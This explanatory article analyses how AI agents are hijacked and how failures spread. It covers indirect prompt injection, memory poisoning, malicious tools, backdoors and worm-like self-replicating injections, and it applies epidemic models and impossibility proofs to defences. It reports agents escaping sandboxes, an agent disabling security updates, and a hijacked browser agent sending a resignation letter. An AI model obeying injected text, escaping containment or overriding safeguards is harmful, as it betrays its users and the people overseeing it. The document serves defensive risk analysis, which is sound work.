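# How Likely AI Agents Are to Be Hacked or to Spread Failures, and How to Contain the Damage

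## What a general-purpose AI agent is and how it can be compromised

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, using tools, memory and access rights. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent asked to "deal with this morning's invoices" opens the mailbox, reads the attachments, fills in a spreadsheet and writes to the supplier whose figures do not add up. The agents companies now sell are general-purpose, so one product can write software, book travel or handle correspondence, depending on which tools the customer connects. Their use began to grow fast in late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a ready-made way for a language model to call other programs.

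An AI agent with access to email, code and money is worth attacking, and it can also cause harm without being attacked. How likely either is, and how likely the problem is to spread to other systems, depends first on how the agent works.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent might handle correspondence for one employee of a company, with the ability to read her email, send messages, edit files and run code. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The model cannot open a mailbox itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives, finds any request to use a tool in the model's reply, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text for the next round. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, chooses a tool, runs it and updates the record until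 it reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a single round in symbols. Let τ be the history of the task so far and ρ the material the agent keeps in storage. The harness builds a context, c = φ(τ, ρ). The model draws an output from a probability distribution that depends on that context, y ~ M(· | c). The harness then turns the output into an action, a = ψ(y, τ, ρ). The model receives everything through c, from the employee's request to a stranger's email. Because the model's output is partly random, a malicious email that fails once may work on a later attempt.

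The stored material includes memory, which holds notes that outlast a single task, such as the employee's preferences or a summary of last week's negotiation. According to *MemLineage* (2026), entries come from either a user's request or the agent itself, and a search step later inserts a few of them into a new prompt. Storage also holds skills, which are add-ons of instructions and code that give the agent a new ability, and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens the assistant uses to log in to other services on the employee's behalf. According to *MalTool* (2026), credentials are often stored in a file on the same device as the memory.

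Different companies often supply different parts of an agent. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between firms that deploy agents, firms that provide tools and harnesses, and the merchants and websites that agents deal with. Carelessness by one supplier can leave an agent open to attack even if the others are careful. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that a well-trained model can still be attacked through a badly configured harness, an over-permissive tool or an exposed environment.

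### One channel for data and commands

Early telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the fix, which was to move the commands to a separate channel. This design became standard in the 1980s. Databases had the same problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which mark part of a request as data so that the database engine cannot run it.

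Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in his CV that tells a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may treat that line as a command. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither separates data from instructions the way a database engine does.

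Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it direct when the attacker is the system's user and types the instructions in, and indirect when a third party plants them in something the system will later process, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. This form is more worrying for the email assistant because the employee is the victim and may never see the text that caused the harm.

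The assistant also differs from ordinary software in its access rights. A conventional mail filter has one job and needs one permission, while the assistant has access to the mailbox, the files and a command line, and the model's output determines which of them it uses. Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" when an outsider steers it into doing what the outsider could not do directly. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. Customers often grant an agent more access than the task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox in the organisation. The guidance adds that a misused agent's actions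 appear in the logs under a trusted identity, which delays detection.

### Five routes in

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) list ten classes of agent risk in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, written on behalf of OWASP, a software security non-profit. Some are ways to compromise an agent, such as poisoning its memory, and others are consequences, such as the misuse of its tools. Grouping the risks by how an attacker gets in gives five routes, some of which attackers have already used outside the laboratory.

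The easiest way to compromise an agent is through the content it reads. If an employee's assistant reads her email, anyone who knows her address can send it text. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions invisible to people viewing a web page could still steer the model. They also describe a two-stage attack, in which a short instruction tells the agent to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

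An attack that manipulates an agent only briefly can have a lasting effect if it changes the agent's stored memory. Suppose an email induces the assistant to save a note that a certain supplier has changed its bank account. Even if the email is then deleted, the assistant can retrieve the note weeks later, when the employee asks it to pay the supplier. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains that such attacks are hard to spot because the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the harm begins with a normal read, and the two happen in different sessions.

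Installed packages and skills bring in other people's code. A malicious add-on can do harm without fooling the model. *MalTool* points out that a tool running on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to the file system, including the agent's memory and credentials. Attackers can publish tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. They can also write instructions into a tool's description, which the harness places in the model's context. Tool servers, which offer tools to agents over a common interface, allow the same kinds of attack remotely.

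An attacker who steals the assistant's credentials doesn't need to manipulate the model. With the assistant's key, he can log in to the mail service as the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that never change or that several agents share. A flaw in the platform that hosts the agent has much the same effect, because whoever controls the harness controls what the model receives and what happens to its output.

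The remaining route starts at the developer, before the employee installs anything. Developers train models on text from across the web, and NIST describes how an attacker might buy lapsed domains that a published training set still points to and put malicious material there. The attacker may use this data poisoning to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Chu notes that the trigger may come after thousands of sessions and may never appear during testing. An intruder in the developer's systems could also alter the model or the harness directly, and every customer would receive the altered version.

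### Attack and accident

An agent can also do damage that nobody intended. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude models trying to complete a task have escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with keeping a server running that switches off security updates because they require restarts.

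Compromise, as used here, requires an attacker who gains influence over what the agent does or access to what it can reach. The distinction between compromise and accident matters for any estimate because accidents should rise roughly with use, and a team that runs the agent on ordinary work will meet the common ones. An attacker searches for the rare input that works and then repeats it, so months of trouble-free use are little evidence of how the agent would hold up under attack. An accident can also lead to a compromise. The same guidance describes a hypothetical case in which overloaded agents start to pass on false results, until one of them picks a malicious tool it would otherwise have had no reason to call. The origin matters less for limiting damage, because an assistant that cannot delete the company's files will not delete them by mistake or on an attacker's orders.

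### Three routes of spread

An attack on one assistant can spread to others because agents pass instructions to each other. NIST describes an email whose text tells the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. If the recipients also have assistants that open their mail, those assistants can do the same. This is called a self-replicating injection, and like a computer worm, it can spread without anyone clicking on anything. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it could also spread through a memory shared between applications.

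An attack can spread between agents through shared credentials or infrastructure without any persuasive text. If one key opens the accounts of all the sales team's assistants, anyone who steals it can access every account. The Australian guidance describes a customer-support agent with a compromised scheduling add-on. The attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds because the company has not separated their environments.

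A shared flaw can make many agents fail, even if they have never communicated. Thousands of assistants may run on the same model, so an email that hijacks one may well hijack the others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports a version of this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its testers developed attacks against an agent in a simulated office, and the attacks also worked on the same model in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings. Engineers call multiple failures from one shared flaw common-cause failures. A faulty update from a supplier can produce them without an attacker. In a cascading failure, by contrast, each fault causes the next, as when one agent gets a figure wrong and another pays that amount.

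### Four meanings of "how likely"

A statement that agents are "likely to be hacked" can refer to any of four quantities, which may differ by orders of magnitude.

The chance that a single attempt succeeds depends heavily on the setting. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a software vendor's article, cites results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, an adaptive attacker, one who revises the attack in response to the target, failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate had reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

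If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 17.8%, that formula passes 78.6% after eight attempts, so the attempts in Anthropic's test were far from independent. The attacks probably succeeded early in some scenarios and kept failing in others. CAISI's figures show the same pattern. On a model from October 2024, average success over five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, whereas independent attempts at 57% would have made success all but certain. Repetition helps an attacker, but the single-attempt figure alone is not enough to calculate by how much.

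The employee's company cares more about the chance that her assistant is compromised within a year. Calculating that chance requires n, the number of serious attempts the assistant will face that year, which depends on who wants to attack it and how easily they can. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the annual chance is just under 10% with a hundred independent attempts and 0.1% with one.

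A firm that runs many agents also faces the risk that at least one will be compromised. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of compromise a year, the chance of at least one compromise that year is 63% among a thousand agents and above 99% among five thousand. Agents that share flaws are not independent, so for the same average rate, years with few or no compromises are more common and bad years are much worse.

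The chance of spread beyond the first victim depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects. Suppose a hijacked assistant writes to 40 contacts, one in ten contacts has an assistant that opens mail unprompted, and one in ten of those assistants follows the instructions and passes them on. The reproduction number is 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the outbreak dies out. If half the contacts have such assistants, and each assistant is still just as hard to fool, the reproduction number is 2 and the outbreak grows.

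No single kind of evidence covers all four quantities. Theory can show whether an attack is possible in principle, but not how often it happens. Controlled tests measure success per attempt for the attacks that the testers tried, which tend to be ones that act immediately. Chu, who classified 116 papers alone, found no benchmark for attacks that lie dormant until a later session. Experiments on spread measure transmission rates in networks that the researchers built. A real incident proves that a route works in practice, but it doesn't show how many agents faced the same attack and survived. Field counts and surveys give the closest estimate of a yearly rate, but they miss compromises that nobody noticed. Tests of defences measure how much a design reduces the success rate or the damage, but their results hold only for attackers no more persistent than those in the test.

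## Why hijacking cannot be ruled out in theory

An email assistant is useful only if other people's messages can change what it does. When a supplier asks to move a meeting to Thursday, the assistant should edit the calendar. An attacker's message arrives through the same channel, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that the assistant will act on the supplier's request and ignore the attacker's.

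### Why the database fix does not carry over

Parameterised queries can prevent SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms, because database commands have a fixed grammar. When a shop's website looks up a customer by name, it sends the database a command with a gap for the name. The database engine determines the command's structure before filling the gap with the visitor's text, so the text cannot change that structure.

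In his December 2025 comparison of SQL injection and prompt injection, David C writes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. He thinks prompt injection may never have a comparable fix. English has no grammar that separates instructions from information, and a filter that looks for known attack phrases fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

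Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace the problem to the arithmetic inside the model. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and "send" gets the same embedding whether the employee or a stranger wrote it. Each layer then updates every position in the text with a weighted sum over the other positions. If T is the set of trusted positions and U the set of untrusted ones, the update is

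h = Σ_{j∈T} α_j W h_j + Σ_{j∈U} α_j W h_j,

where the α's are weights that the model computes and W is a matrix learned in training. A model that set the second sum to zero would be unable to read the email at all. After the addition, no label records which part of the result came from whom.

Models learn to tell instructions and user text apart to some degree. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Pant and colleagues measured a statistical distance between them of 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer they sampled. Training can increase that separation, but it remains a learned tendency.

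### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the idea of a confused deputy by describing an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had the right to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found them sufficient and let it overwrite the billing records.

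The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did. Hardy argued that the compiler acted on authority from two parties and had no way to specify whose it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

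The email assistant is in the compiler's position because it holds the employee's rights while reading strangers' requests. Hardy could repair the compiler because each write came from a particular line of code, and a programmer could attach the right capability to that line. A model's decision to forward a file depends on everything in its context at once, so nobody can reliably attribute the decision to one party. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to limit what the model can do, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

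### Whether the problem is permanent

Developers of agents have largely accepted that hijacking cannot be ruled out. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI had trained a second model to attack the agent, and one attack that model found was an email planted in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

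The comparison with scams is also the best reply to the pessimists. Fraudsters deceive human clerks, but companies still employ clerks. They limit how much one clerk can pay out and require a second signature for large sums. On this view, whether deception is possible matters less than how often it happens and how much damage it does. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) combines these factors in a simple expression. If an attacker is behind a given use with probability α, gets past the safeguards with probability σ and then causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. Better training reduces σ, and narrower access rights reduce λ.

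Critics doubt that reducing σ is enough. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, says that simulated attacks catch obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". The comparison with clerks is also imperfect, because an attacker can buy the same agent, test attacks on it in private until one works, and then use that attack on every other copy, which he cannot do with a human clerk.

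More recent models have strengthened the optimists' case, but tests can't establish that the rate of successful attacks is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is good evidence of a low rate in that setting. However, zero successes in n independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n, or 2.3% here, and that bound assumes the scenarios resemble what real attackers will try.

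The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Nobody has shown how to stop every attack with the model alone. Whether attacks succeed rarely enough to call the problem "solved" for a particular job depends on the job and on how many attempts the agent will face.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

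In November 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates after one, 10 and 100 attempts, which allow a test of this formula. Gray Swan, a security firm, had collected the attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes Anthropic's chart, which covers five models that their makers have since replaced. The predictions below apply the formula to each model's single-attempt rate.

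| Model | 1 attempt, observed | 10 attempts, formula | 10 attempts, observed | 100 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | >99.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | >99.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | >99.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | >99.9% | 87.8% |

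The formula overestimates the attack success rate every time, and for Opus 4.5 the error grows from about 4 percentage points at 10 attempts to 36 at 100. The most likely reason is again that scenarios differ in difficulty. If 63% of scenarios were open to attack, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% were immune, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. This is almost exactly what Gray Swan observed for Opus 4.5. The real spread of difficulty is surely less tidy, but differences in difficulty are enough to explain the error.

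Differences in difficulty also make the attempts correlated. In the imagined case, an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing an immune scenario, and his chance on the eleventh attempt is 3.3% instead of 4.7%. Attempts can also be correlated because attackers reuse ideas. If one fake message from an administrator fails against a model, a reworded copy will probably fail too.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in jailbreaking, where a user tries to make a model break its own rules. The formula held for each of 159 harmful requests tried repeatedly, but the average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly because a minority had tiny chances of success. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since every request eventually worked on it and its average rose faster. Against a patient attacker,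 the number of tasks on which an agent is almost immune therefore matters more than the average success rate of a single attempt.

Gray Swan's figures are a better test of the formula than of Opus 4.5, because Anthropic later reported that it and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the benchmark. In the updated results, which cover only indirect injection, in 19 scenarios, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 16.5% after 100 attempts. The formula also overestimated the attacker's success in a separate browser test, in which a program checked each outcome. With extended reasoning switched off, 5.06% of individual attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. From that rate, the formula gives successful attacks in 40% of scenarios after ten attempts, but the attacker succeeded in only 16.2% of the 389 scenarios.

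### From one agent to a fleet

For a company with N agents that each face k attempts, the exponent becomes Nk. Ten thousand assistants that each read ten malicious emails a year face 100,000 attempts. To keep the chance of even one hijack that year below 1%, the attacker's success rate would have to be about one in ten million per attempt or lower. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating such a rate would take about 30 million attempts without a success, far more than any of the tests above included.

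Copies of one model do not fail independently, though, and Anthropic notes that a single malicious web page could compromise any agent that reads it. Suppose a thousand agents read the same page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it. If their chances are independent, at least one hijack is almost certain and about ten are expected. If the agents always react alike, there is a 99% chance that none is hijacked and a 1% chance that all thousand are. The average is ten in both cases, but a company that can survive ten hijacks may not survive a thousand. Real fleets fall between these two cases, because a model's output is partly random and agents read the page during different tasks.

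The formula also leaves out the attacker's choices. He can rehearse before sending anything, which raises p for the attack he finally uses, or give up after three failures, which lowers k. Counting hijacks doesn't measure harm either, since hijacking an agent that can only read a public calendar does little damage.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Several recent papers each prove that a particular type of defence cannot be perfect. They differ in where the defence sits and what they assume about it.

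Pant and colleagues consider defences inside the model. They show that the lowest possible error in guessing whether a representation came from a trusted source is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the trusted and untrusted distributions. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They overlap at the input because trusted and untrusted text share words, and the authors assume they also overlap in deeper layers. The paper adds that training covers a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker can try an unlimited number. Training alone therefore cannot guarantee safety, though this doesn't prove that every model can be hijacked by some phrasing. The authors tried five injection techniques on two small models, and both models refused the harmful request every time.

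A defence can also sit in front of the model and rewrite prompts. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no such wrapper can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, turn similar prompts into similar rewrites, and make every result safe. Along a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, a wrapper with the first two properties leaves every prompt unchanged up to the border of the safe region. By continuity, it must also leave the border prompt unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe. The basic theorem yields only a borderline prompt, and a further condition is needed to show that clearly unsafe ones remain. The theorem doesn't apply to filters that reject suspicious text instead of rewriting it, to checks on the model's output, or to human review.

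Rejecting suspicious text has a different limit. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that filters have to decide quickly and with little computation, while the model behind them can reason at length. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) exploit that difference with a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to write but slow to decode. An attacker hides an instruction in the puzzle. The model has time to solve it, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a model built for the purpose, which the researchers acknowledge may behave in a contrived way. It shows that for some models, such attacks can get past every filter that is much faster than the model, but it does not show this for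 any commercial model.

Some filters cannot be exact, even with unlimited computing time. Amer and colleagues prove that a filter on a model's output can block everything forbidden and pass everything allowed only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. When the outputs are programs, there is often no such algorithm. For example, any program can be changed to delete the user's files when it finishes. To decide whether the changed program is harmful, a filter must decide whether the original ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Amer and colleagues' theorem assumes a model that can produce text of any length. With a length limit, an exact filter exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find. The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error, so a filter could be imperfect and still almost always right.

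None of these proofs shows that an attacker can make an agent do something the software around it prevents. Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which separate software authorises the tool calls. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on named actions, provided it observes every action and can stop it. If the harness has no way to make payments, no email can cause the assistant to make one. The difficulty returns when the content of a permitted action is harmful, such as a confidential figure in an ordinary reply, because the monitor must then judge text.

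*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that certain restricted agents leak nothing extra through injected tool calls if, upon first reading untrusted text, they lose the tools an attacker could invoke. The proof applies only to agents that fix their plan before reading that text, and it covers leaks but not other damage. The restriction also limits what an agent can do. For example, an assistant that loses its send function when it opens an email cannot reply to it.

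## Mathematical models of how failures spread

If no design guarantees that an agent will resist every attack, the damage depends partly on how many other agents are compromised after the first. Epidemiologists have studied the same question for diseases since the 1920s, and researchers who study agents have borrowed their equations. Modeling failures without an attacker also requires calculating how errors accumulate and how safeguards fail together.

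### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, can be written as a product of three quantities:

R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days until cleaned

Suppose an infected email assistant writes to 8 other assistants a day, each message has a 5% chance of infecting its recipient, and administrators clean the assistant after 2 days. Then R, the average number of assistants that each infected one infects, is 8 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.8. The first assistant infects 0.8 others on average, those infect 0.64, and so on until the infection dies out, having reached an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 assistants, including the first. If each message has a 15% chance of infecting its recipient instead, R is 2.4 and the infection spreads.

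It doesn't reach everyone at once, because infected agents increasingly write to agents that already have the infection. Let i be the infected share of agents, c the contacts per day, p the chance of transmission and D the days until cleaned. In the simplest model,

di/dt = cp·i(1 − i) − i/D,

where the first term counts new infections and the second counts cleaned agents. The two terms balance when i = 1 − 1/R, which is 58% for R = 2.4. At that point only 42% of contacts reach a clean agent, and 2.4 × 0.42 is 1. The model assumes that a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. If cleaning also made agents immune, the outbreak would end by itself, though about 88% of agents would have caught the infection by then.

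Outbreaks with the same R can spread at very different speeds. In the example, R is 2.4 and infections at first double about once a day. If agents made a hundred times as many contacts and administrators cleaned infected agents a hundred times faster, R would still be 2.4, but infections would double about every 14 minutes.

Luck also matters while few agents are infected. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, models this stage as a branching process, in which each infected agent makes k contacts and each contact succeeds with probability p. If k is 16 and p is 15%, R is again 2.4. About one outbreak in ten still dies out by chance, though an attacker can start another.

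### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) was the first paper to apply such a model to AI agents. Its agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. Each agent had a role, a short chat history and an album of up to ten images. In every round, the software randomly split the agents into pairs of one questioner and one answerer. The questioner picked an image from its album and asked about it, and the answerer stored the image in its own album.

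Gu and colleagues attacked the agents with a single image, making tiny alterations that they optimised against the model itself. They designed the alterations to make an agent pick this image whatever it planned to talk about, and then to make both agents in the conversation produce a chosen harmful sentence. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the malicious one out of its album.

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

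dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The division by two is there because only questioners transmit, and an agent is a questioner half the time. This is the simple model above with R = β/(2γ). If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers, c, settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. Otherwise it falls to zero. A carrier produces the harmful sentence with probability α, so the share of agents that misbehave is αc.

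The time to infect a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. An attacker who jailbreaks agents one at a time would need a thousand times as many rounds for a billion agents as for a million.

In simulations with 256 agents and one initial carrier, about 98% of agents were producing the harmful sentence after 24 rounds. Ordinary injected instructions, written as text or drawn into an image, infected none of them. Shrinking the album from ten images to two sped up recovery and cut the share of misbehaving agents after 16 rounds from 78% to 54%, but the infection still took over eventually. Agents kept passing on some weaker images but stopped producing the exact sentence, so β stayed high while α collapsed.

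The paper is best known for its run with a million agents. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues planted the image in 1,024 agents at the start of that run, although the caption of their main chart describes only one. Almost all agents were infected before round 32. By the paper's formula, starting from a single agent would have delayed the spread by at least 14 rounds but not prevented it.

The model's other simplifications matter more. Every agent is equally likely to meet every other, β and γ never change, and nobody notices the attack or repairs anything. The agents only chat and exchange images, and the attacker knows which AI model they run. In a second experiment, half the agents ran one AI model and half ran another. Nearly all of them still became infected, but Gu and colleagues had optimised the image against both models. Their result shows that the threshold equation can describe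 a population of agents, but it does not provide values of β and γ for agents working in companies.

### What later models changed

Later researchers moved from doctored images to text, which is what most agents exchange. The requirement for spreading is much the same. *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack* explains that a text can compromise a whole group only if agents are very likely to repeat it, regardless of what else is in their memories.

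Agents can also stay infected much longer than in Agent Smith, where an infected agent recovered by looking at other pictures. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that writes itself into the configuration file of an agent on OpenClaw, a popular open-source platform. The harness loads that file at the start of every session, so the infection remains until somebody finds and deletes it. R can then be above one even when the chance of transmission is low.

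However, the probability of transmission, p, need not be constant. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants never contact each other, and an attack travels only through documents that their users exchange. An assistant must keep the attack in memory and write it into a later document, which another assistant must read and do the same. The probability of transmission is the product of the probabilities of these steps. Assistants also paraphrase and omit things, which damages the attack a little more at each hop. To counter this, infected assistants in the study send new documents to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack. Without such a server, a model with constant p would overestimate how far the attack travels. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models infection through a shared library of skills, explicitly assumes that p is constant, meaning that agents are as likely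 to copy from infected skills that other agents wrote as from the attacker's original.

Models also differ in how well they resist infection. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single R with a matrix whose entries give the number of infections that an agent of one type causes among agents of another. The matrix's largest eigenvalue then serves as R. Suppose each infected agent makes 16 contacts before it is clean again, and an injection succeeds 20% of the time against model A and 2% against model B. If every agent runs A, R is 3.2. If half run B and all mix freely, an infected agent makes 8 contacts with each type, so R is 8 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.02 = 1.76. If agents contact only others on the same model, R among the A agents is 3.2 again, and the B agents' resistance protects only the B agents.

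### Hubs and shared memory

Networks with about the same average number of contacts per agent can carry very different risks. Suppose a scheduling agent exchanges messages with 100 assistants that never message each other, so the average agent has about two contacts. An infected assistant infects the scheduler with probability p, and the scheduler then infects 99p of the other assistants on average. One infected assistant thus leads to an average of 99p² more, which exceeds one when p is above about 10%. If the same agents were arranged in a ring, with two neighbours each, a newly infected agent would have only one uninfected neighbour. The chain would die out at any p below 100%, provided each agent had only one chance to infect each neighbour.

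When agents share a memory or message board, one agent's entry reaches all the readers. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, an infected agent on a forum that everyone reads has contacts equal to the number of agents minus one. At 2026 success rates for prompt injection, even the most resistant model in the study passes the threshold once the forum has more than ten agents. Whether a model passes depends only on the product of contacts and success rate, so making it ten times harder to fool doesn't help if its owner also connects it to ten times as many agents. In the study, 12 of 15 published trading designs use the same family of models, so an attack tuned for that family would have a similar chance of success at almost every hop.

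The real network may contain links that the model leaves out. Wu and colleagues audited 14 public set-ups for testing agents on separate tasks. In the default configuration of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, they started a small server in one container (an isolated environment for running a program) and read the server's contents from another container. Cutting the receiving container's network access stopped this. They supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that a path existed but not that an agent would have found it.

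### Errors that compound

Harmful behaviour can start and spread among agents without an attacker. Even if it is rare in any one agent, it is likely to occur somewhere in a large fleet, as with rare hijacks. Whether it spreads depends on how other agents react. Wu and colleagues found that four model set-ups did harm in at most 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they took over harmful work that another agent had started. The researchers had planted that work, and did not test whether the agents that received it would pass it on.

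Small error rates also add up within a single task. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, and every step must succeed, an n-step task succeeds with probability rⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation is often too pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. An agent that fixes four in five of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.2% per step and completes 82% of 100-step tasks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that agents do unusually well at software because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Long-range planning often has no such check, and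 an early mistake affects every later step. Errors can also go unchecked in a cascading failure, because the next agent in the chain may have no reason to doubt the figure it receives.

### Why extra checkers disappoint

Having several agents check the work reduces missed errors, but much less if the checkers miss errors for the same reason. Suppose three checkers each miss 5% of errors. If they fail independently, all three miss the same error with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as an ambiguous instruction. The shared cause alone lets through 0.5% of errors, and the independent misses add less than 0.01%. The total is about 40 times the rate for independent failures, and adding a fourth checker affected by the same cause would hardly lower it.

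*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote, and some railway and aircraft systems already compared the output of two versions. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. All 27 finished programs passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

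Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

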